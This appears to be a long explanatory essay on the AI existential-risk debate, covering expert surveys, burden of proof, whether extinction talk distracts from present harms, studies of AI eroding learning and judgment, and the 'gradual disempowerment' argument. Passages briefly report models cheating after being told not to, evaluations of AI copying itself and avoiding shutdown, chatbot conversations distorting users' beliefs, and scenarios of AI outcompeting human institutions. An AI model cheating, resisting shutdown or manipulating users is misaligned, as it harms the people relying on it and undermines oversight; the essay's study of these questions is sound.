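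Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell), complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out the main venues for AI ethics. She had received an invitation but ignored it, because she generally doesn't answer such emails from strangers. She suspects that ignoring such invitations skews the sample toward junior people.

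### What the numbers are worth

A commenter in *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that most machine learning researchers have a probability of catastrophe in mind at all. In the commenter's view, they'll write down a number if surveyed, but it doesn't guide anything they do.

There is some evidence for this. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for extinction risks in the form "1 in X." Their answers were nearly a million times lower than other people's. AI Impacts reasonably replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that a person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.

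But respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave inconsistent forecasts about automation. They said machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2098. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart.

People can also repeat a famous estimate without working it out again, and language models may do the same. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of the human researchers had ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the surveys. Of the models'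 answers, 18% cited surveys, experts or forecasters.

The estimates of well-known insiders are even harder to combine, because they are about different events. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years, based on a study of more than 270 experts. The study defined catastrophe as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

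The surveys show that some people who work on AI are worried, but they don't measure the risk. AI Impacts claims little more than this, and calls the numbers rough estimates that justify further investigation.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the latest respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He's right that outsiders have no consensus to defer to, but the same split shows that the field hasn't found the risk to be negligible.

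### Who has to prove what

If expert opinion can't settle the matter, the burden of proof may seem to fall on the side making the dramatic claim. The AI safety researcher who listed how the Toronto debaters talked past each other also answered Mitchell on this point.

He first argues that no one should be 99% confident that powerful AI is more than 30 years away. Thirty years before the debate, the kind of neural network behind today's AI was an obscure specialty, and people boasted about home computers with eight megabytes of memory. He agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but other researchers are working on causal reasoning, built-in knowledge of physics and much else, and he doesn't see how anyone could know that all of them will fail for three decades. He objects just as strongly to 99% confidence that powerful AI will arrive within 30 years.

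Mitchell never gave a percentage, so her critic may be arguing against more confidence than she has. But a much weaker claim wouldn't support her conclusion that dangerous AI is unrealistic for the foreseeable future. It would be odd for her to say that if she thought there was even a 20% chance of it within 30 years.

This holds unless the foreseeable future is shorter than 30 years. He replies that people routinely plan that far ahead when they build infrastructure, save for retirement or discuss the climate of 2053.

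His last point is that a risk isn't negligible just because estimates of it lack scientific grounding. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships getting a little closer to Earth each year, nobody could produce a validated mathematical model of the chance that the aliens would wipe us out, but it would be absurd to dismiss the chance for that reason.

The alien comparison is slightly unfair, because everyone in the story can see the ships. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and whether one is coming is a large part of the dispute. But his example still shows that a lack of validated models is a reason to be unsure, not a reason to be confident that nothing will happen.

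A very low probability is usually a strong claim, which people find hard to accept because it feels like the modest, default position. LeCun compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, but scientists have evidence for the asteroid estimate. They can count craters and track the large asteroids whose orbits come near ours, so they have a reason to say that the risk in any one year is tiny. Nobody has done anything similar for AI. A skeptic who wants a number as low as the asteroid one needs an argument that would rarely be wrong, and arguments about the future of AI have often been wrong, in both directions.

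Still, not every frightening story deserves a hearing, because anyone can invent a disaster and challenge others to disprove it. People who fear AI have to offer a mechanism, and evidence that its parts are real, before anyone needs to answer them. Models that cheat after being asked not to are evidence for only one part of such a mechanism.

Bengio thinks a company that wants to build an AI smarter than people should have to show that it is safe, a view close to Tegmark's in Toronto. In his 2024 essay on arguments against taking AI safety seriously, he says that nobody currently knows how to make such an AI behave as its developers intend. He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, since he doesn't think the probability of disaster is tiny. In his 2023 FAQ on catastrophic risks, he likewise treated deep uncertainty as a reason to prepare.

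The amount of evidence required should depend on the action it is meant to justify. A plausible danger is enough to justify spending a few million dollars on safety research. Halting an industry would deprive people of a great deal, including medicines that AI might help discover, so Mitchell and LeCun can reasonably demand much more evidence before accepting a halt.

It also matters who has the evidence, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report "is missing too much." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is extremely worried, also said the debate urgently needed far more and far better evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing data could have helped competitors. That may well be true, but both sides are left arguing about numbers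 that only the company can see.

### Twenty-two people who couldn't persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what evidence would change people's minds about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people. Those worried about AI were all experts in the field, while the skeptics were mainly "superforecasters," people with unusually good records at predicting world events.

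After working through the question together, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much toward the other.

The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of 20. (This is an average over both possible answers, so it is small partly because some of the participants already felt fairly sure what the answer would be.)

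No evaluator appears to have announced such a finding as of November 2026. The Hugging Face attack came closer than anything before it, but OpenAI could still switch its agents off. The question will remain open for more than three more years.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This covers more outcomes than the earlier forecasts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the skeptics evidently weren't confident that AI would turn out well. They mostly thought that a disaster, if it came, would take much longer than the worried group feared.

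Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics and world affairs, and they have done worse on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd admits that he underestimated it too.

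This should make us trust the 0.12% estimate somewhat less, especially if it depended on slow progress. It doesn't show that the 20% estimate is correct, because someone can accurately predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it kills anyone.

An outsider who can't tell which group is right should end up with an estimate well above the skeptics'. If you are 90% sure the skeptics are right, and think the worried group is right otherwise, your estimate should be about 2%. To get down to 0.2%, you'd have to be more than 99.5% sure the skeptics are right.

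### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Mitchell's other complaint could be correct even if the risk is real. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda and colleagues, 2025) treats the distraction argument as one of three common objections that deserve a proper philosophical reconstruction. It needs roughly these premises:

1. Talk about extinction reduces the attention that people give to present harms, such as bias and disinformation.
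2. Less attention means that people do less about those harms.
3. This loss is worse than whatever we gain by discussing extinction.

The last premise assumes that the risk of extinction is low. If the risk were 10%, diverting some attention from disinformation would be justified, so the argument can't be used to show that the risk is low.

The safety researcher who answered Mitchell on evidence objects that by this logic any problem could be called a distraction from any other, such as climate change from obesity. This is a bit glib, since people do have to set priorities. His better point is that the present and future problems overlap. It is hard to look inside a large AI model and see why it does what it does, which makes it harder both to find bias and to control a more powerful system.

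Bengio has written that people asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks, because the subject would use up all the public's attention. He found it strange that anyone in a democracy would want to suppress one issue to protect another.

The first premise is a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Then they said how worried they were about various dangers.

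The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained by far the bigger concern.

AI researchers also seem able to hold both worries at once. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said so about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The same respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or something similar. In a separate survey with more than 4,000 respondents, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The experiments are much better evidence, though, because a survey can't show what respondents would have worried about if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

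The experiments also have limits. Reading a few headlines isn't like living through years of coverage, and the worries people report in a survey may have little to do with what they read, whom they vote for or what they ask of politicians. An editor with room for one AI story on the front page, or a legislature with time for one AI bill, still has to choose.

Mitchell's complaint is more plausible for institutions than for individual readers. Mother Jones observes that a small circle of nonprofits concerned mainly with existential risks has nearly monopolized the term "AI safety." If a government seeks safety advice only from them, researchers who study biased hiring software may not be consulted, even if the public is as worried about bias as ever.

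People can worry about both extinction and bias, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars twice. Whether a grant for extinction research takes money from work on present harms depends on what the donor would otherwise have funded. Some of the donors that Techdirt lists behind AI Impacts have long been interested in the far future, and without the fear of extinction from AI they might have spent the money on pandemics or asteroids. A government research agency with a fixed AI budget would be a clearer case of competition. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study budgets, so their result doesn't show how often extinction research takes money from work on present harms.

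## Loss of human agency without a rogue machine

Krakauer also thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from a more urgent problem, but his main concern is that people will stop thinking for themselves, rather than bias or disinformation. In *Will A.I. Harm Us?*, Krakauer (2016) wrote that he didn't fear HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so much as "an aggressive App, imperfect and partial, that diminishes autonomy." In this scenario, the app does what its makers promised and people like it, but after some years they can't manage without it.

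### The abacus and the calculator

Krakauer starts from the cognitive artifact, the design researcher Donald Norman's term for an object that helps people remember, search or calculate. The astrolabe, an instrument for finding stars and planets, helped with all three. Krakauer argues that people have had artificial intelligence in this sense for thousands of years.

He calls an artifact complementary if it trains its user. People who practice on an abacus for long enough can picture the beads and calculate without one. Maps and slide rules work in much the same way. He calls an artifact competitive if it replaces the skill, as a pocket calculator or satellite navigation does. He writes that if we lose a competitive artifact, we are "no better than when we started."

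Two months later, in *Complexity & Stupidity* (2016), a Waking Up podcast interview, he went further and said that a person without their calculator is "probably worse" off than before, having forgotten how to do long division. On this view, the calculator erodes a skill people already had, which is more harmful than failing to teach them a new one.

He also thinks that losing one skill can weaken others. He says that learning the abacus helps with language and geometry as well as arithmetic, and that reading maps teaches people to reason about space in general, so a driver who gives up maps may get worse at spatial reasoning as well as navigation. As another example, he mentions that Einstein and the architect Frank Lloyd Wright both said the wooden blocks they played with as children had helped them. This is weak evidence, because millions of other children played with blocks too.

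Krakauer thinks we should ask whether we can count on a device always being there, and what else we lose by relying on it. He doesn't want to take away people's phones. He points out that cars make us unfit and kill a great many people, and that we accept them because they are so useful.

The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for IEET, criticizes Krakauer for not defining his two categories precisely. Danaher instead sorts devices by whether users can re-create in their heads what the device does. A calculator doesn't show its method, so someone who uses one to multiply 1,237 by 456 learns nothing about how to get 564,072.

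The labels "competitive" and "complementary" fit uses of a language model better than the model itself. A student can ask a chatbot for the answer to a multiplication problem, which is a competitive use, or ask it to explain long multiplication and check each step, which is a complementary one. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, Microsoft researcher Sarkar (2025) argues that developers could design AI to help people think better as well as finish tasks.

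James Evans also hopes for AI that complements people, but in a different sense. In the University of Chicago's *Are we making AI too human*, he describes "cognitive aliens" with senses and memories unlike ours, which would help us discover things we couldn't conceive of. Nobody could internalize such a machine as they would an abacus. We might not lose any skill we already have, but scientists would depend on the machine completely.

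### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can test Krakauer's idea by letting people work with AI and then taking it away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They randomly assigned classes to practice math with ordinary course materials, a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, or a version of the chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers. Then everyone took an exam without AI.

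Students with the standard chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than a control group that never had a chatbot, but 17% lower on the exam. They didn't think they had learned any less. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same on the exam.

The standard chatbot therefore behaved like a competitive artifact. The hint-giving version removed the harm but produced no clear benefit, so it was unlike an abacus, which is supposed to leave its users more capable.

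A smaller experiment received far more publicity. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people in the Boston area to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. StarTalk's *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna* dwells on how many students couldn't quote their own work. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group couldn't, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups.

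That difference is too large to be chance, but it isn't very surprising, because people rarely remember sentences they didn't write. Low brain activity during a task isn't a sign of damage, since someone using a calculator also thinks less about arithmetic. The best test of lasting effects was a fourth session in which people switched methods, but only 18 people took part.

Adults learning a skill for their job show a similar pattern. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. Participants who asked it for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had it write everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so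 those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

In all three experiments, people failed to learn something. None of them shows that AI makes people forget what they already know, which is Krakauer's stronger claim. The best evidence for that claim comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the colon that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the system and in 22.4% afterward. Because the study compared two periods and was not an experiment, the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

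Krakauer cares most about judgment, which is harder to measure than skill at math or colonoscopy. In 2016 he imagined an app that knows your finances and interests and tells you whom to vote for. By 2023, something like it was easy to build. When the host of The Jim Rutt Show proposed that everyone use AI agents to filter their news and messages, Krakauer objected that this would outsource human judgment. He said he avoids social media altogether and tells students to read physical books.

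In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by scripting messages to a partner that the user then sent word for word. But even at half that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have tens of thousands of such cases daily. Users also tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so companies that train models on such ratings may unintentionally make the problem worse.

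### From weaker minds to a catastrophe

Krakauer presents the erosion of thought as an alternative worry to extinction, but it could also make extinction more likely. The last step of the standard argument is that people fail to correct AI systems with bad goals, and to correct a system, someone has to notice that its work is wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about debugging, which is the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's code.

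Rutt described another route, in which people delegate one ability after another until they have forgotten how to run their own civilization, and a huge solar storm then knocks out the power grid for years. He said astronomers expect a storm that large about once every 500 years, which would mean roughly an 18% chance in any century. The scenario requires that nobody keeps the old skills or protects the grid, and people have a strong incentive to do both. But it meets the definition of an existential catastrophe if the survivors can never rebuild.

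In the same conversation, Krakauer complained that people who talk about existential risk ignore precedent. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on some genetic engineering within a few years of inventing it, and governments signed nuclear treaties soon after the Cuban missile crisis. By his estimate, modest measures such as traffic lights, seat belts and driving tests have cut deaths per mile driven in the United States by about 95% in a century. He would rather regulate AI in this way than adopt drastic proposals based on science fiction.

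The precedents are good but don't fit his own worry well. People made cars safer because crashes are obvious and someone counts the deaths. The Turkish students, however, didn't notice they had learned less, and no agency publishes figures on lost judgment.

### Armies and companies that can't afford to wait

An individual can follow Krakauer's example and ignore a technology, but companies and armies may not have that choice. Tegmark told The Hub that the most obvious way for AI to wipe us out was by outcompeting us, yet this was "remarkably little discussed." In his scenario, a company that keeps its human workers loses to one that replaces them with better and cheaper AI. The same then happens to companies with human chief executives, armies with human generals, and finally countries with human governments. People end up neither in control nor needed for anything, which Tegmark considers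 the first step toward extinction.

How fast this happens depends on how much delegating to AI helps companies grow. Suppose companies that delegate start with a tenth of a market and grow 20% a year, while the rest grow 5%. They will have nine-tenths of the market in about 33 years. If the companies that delegate grow only 6% a year, it will take more than 460 years, and society will have plenty of time to change the rules.

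Competition also has to reward removing people, not just using AI. If a general with an AI adviser beats an AI general, competition favors keeping the human. In chess, teams of people and programs once beat programs alone, but people now add very little. War and business are much messier than chess, so people might remain useful there for longer.

Griffiths put a version of this scenario to Mitchell, describing a "subtle but relentless loss of human agency." She rejected it, saying that humans are too big a part of what AI is and that she saw no evidence that AI would soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace "every aspect" of what people do.

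That was a reasonable description of AI in June 2023, but AI has become much more autonomous since then. The scenario also doesn't require AI to replace every aspect of human life. People could keep their hobbies, their friendships and many of their jobs while losing most of their influence over what companies and governments do.

Mitchell argued in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that it is a fallacy to think an AI that can do a set of tasks can do the job those tasks belong to. In 2016, Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

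This is good evidence against quick forecasts of unemployment. But a person can keep a job and still lose control of the decisions. Radiologists, for example, could stay employed while their hospital expects them to approve whatever the software says and they gradually lose the ability to disagree with it.

Mitchell has some concerns about this too. Asked whether she would enter the field if she were starting out today, she said she would be worried. Her son, who is studying for a PhD in machine learning, fears that AI will soon be doing all the research, and she doesn't know whether she would think the same in his place. She also recalled asking a panel of scientists whether AI would add to human understanding of the world, and said they responded by asking why anyone should care.

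### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the competition scenario into a full argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They define the danger as humans gradually losing influence over society as AI replaces them in its institutions, without a sudden takeover.

They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately steer these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also need people to function. A government that treats its citizens too badly may run short of taxes, soldiers and officials. A general strike can bring down a government when people do most of the country's work, but it would only be a nuisance if they did 2% of it.

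AI could remove that need in all three areas:

| Institution | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | How this makes other losses harder to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers and customers | AI does the work, and companies sell mostly to one another | People have less money for campaigns, newspapers and lawsuits |
| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on | AI produces most of what people read and watch, and keeps many of them company | People find it harder to see the problem or agree on what to do |
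| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Taxes come from AI companies, and AI does the policing and paperwork | Governments hesitate to restrain the companies that fund them |

Today, people who are losing out in one area can often get help from another. Workers who can't bargain with an employer can vote for a minimum wage, and citizens whose government ignores them can go on strike or turn to the press. If people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at about the same time, each remedy weakens as the problem it was supposed to fix gets worse.

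In this argument, people could lose agency even if no AI wants power or disobeys anyone. Each decision to replace a person may be sensible for whoever makes it. Some oil-funded states are an imperfect comparison. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, though even oil states still need human soldiers and police.

The argument is weakest in the step from losing influence to losing everything. People start out owning all the companies and writing all the laws, unlike the horses they are usually compared to, whose numbers in America collapsed once tractors and cars did their work. Modern societies also look after many people who do no paid work, including children and pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion holds only if these protections also fail permanently.

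### Whether a cultural technology could do this

If Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans are right to compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, the comparison counts against stories in which a machine decides to seize control. But markets and bureaucracies can hurt people without wanting anything, and gradual disempowerment requires no more than that, so the comparison mostly helps explain how people could lose power to large models.

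The argument that people could lose agency without a rogue machine is weaker in one respect if models can only recombine what people have written. Such models will keep needing people to write new things, and whoever supplies something essential has bargaining power. This is close to Mitchell's remark that humans are a big part of AI. But millions of writers who can't coordinate have little power over a few large companies, and Farrell and colleagues expect power to move away from the people who supply the data. Developers also increasingly train models by trial and error, which requires less human writing.

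As of November 2026, neither Mitchell nor Krakauer was known to have replied directly to *Gradual Disempowerment*. The closest thing to a reply from complexity researchers is an earlier essay, published in The Economist in June 2023, in which Farrell and Shalizi compared language models to markets and bureaucracies, describing these as monsters that people have long lived among. They later wrote with Gopnik and Evans that it took societies a lot of effort to temper such technologies with new laws and institutions.

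This is a serious answer, because industrial capitalism looked at least as inhuman to many people in the 19th century as AI does now. But the workers who tamed it could stop the factories, and governments that wanted large armies had a reason to keep workers content. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will take away that kind of leverage. The historical record is reassuring only if people write the new rules while they still have that leverage.

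### What the critics say

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who takes the risk of AI takeover very seriously, was skeptical of the paper in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that humans would lose power in this way if developers had cheaply solved the problem of making each AI do what its user intends. He argued that people with obedient and extremely capable AI advisers could ask whether they were losing influence and how to stop it.

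Good advice would help, but some of these problems come from competition rather than ignorance. A general who knows that handing decisions to AI is bad for humanity may still do it if the enemy has done so. AI advisers might make a real difference by helping rivals negotiate and verify an agreement, but the rivals would still have to want one. People with little money might also have worse advisers than the companies they deal with.

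Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology," object to an earlier step in the argument. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly and people to spend a growing share of their work controlling it. They argue that poorly supervised AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business, so companies that delegate recklessly will often lose out to competitors. The self-driving car industry provides some support for this view, since companies that had serious accidents fell behind more careful rivals.

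But everyone notices a car crash. Competition will punish careless delegation less when the harm falls on someone else or takes decades to appear. And if supervision becomes the main human job, much depends on whether supervisors like the Polish doctors can still do the work themselves.
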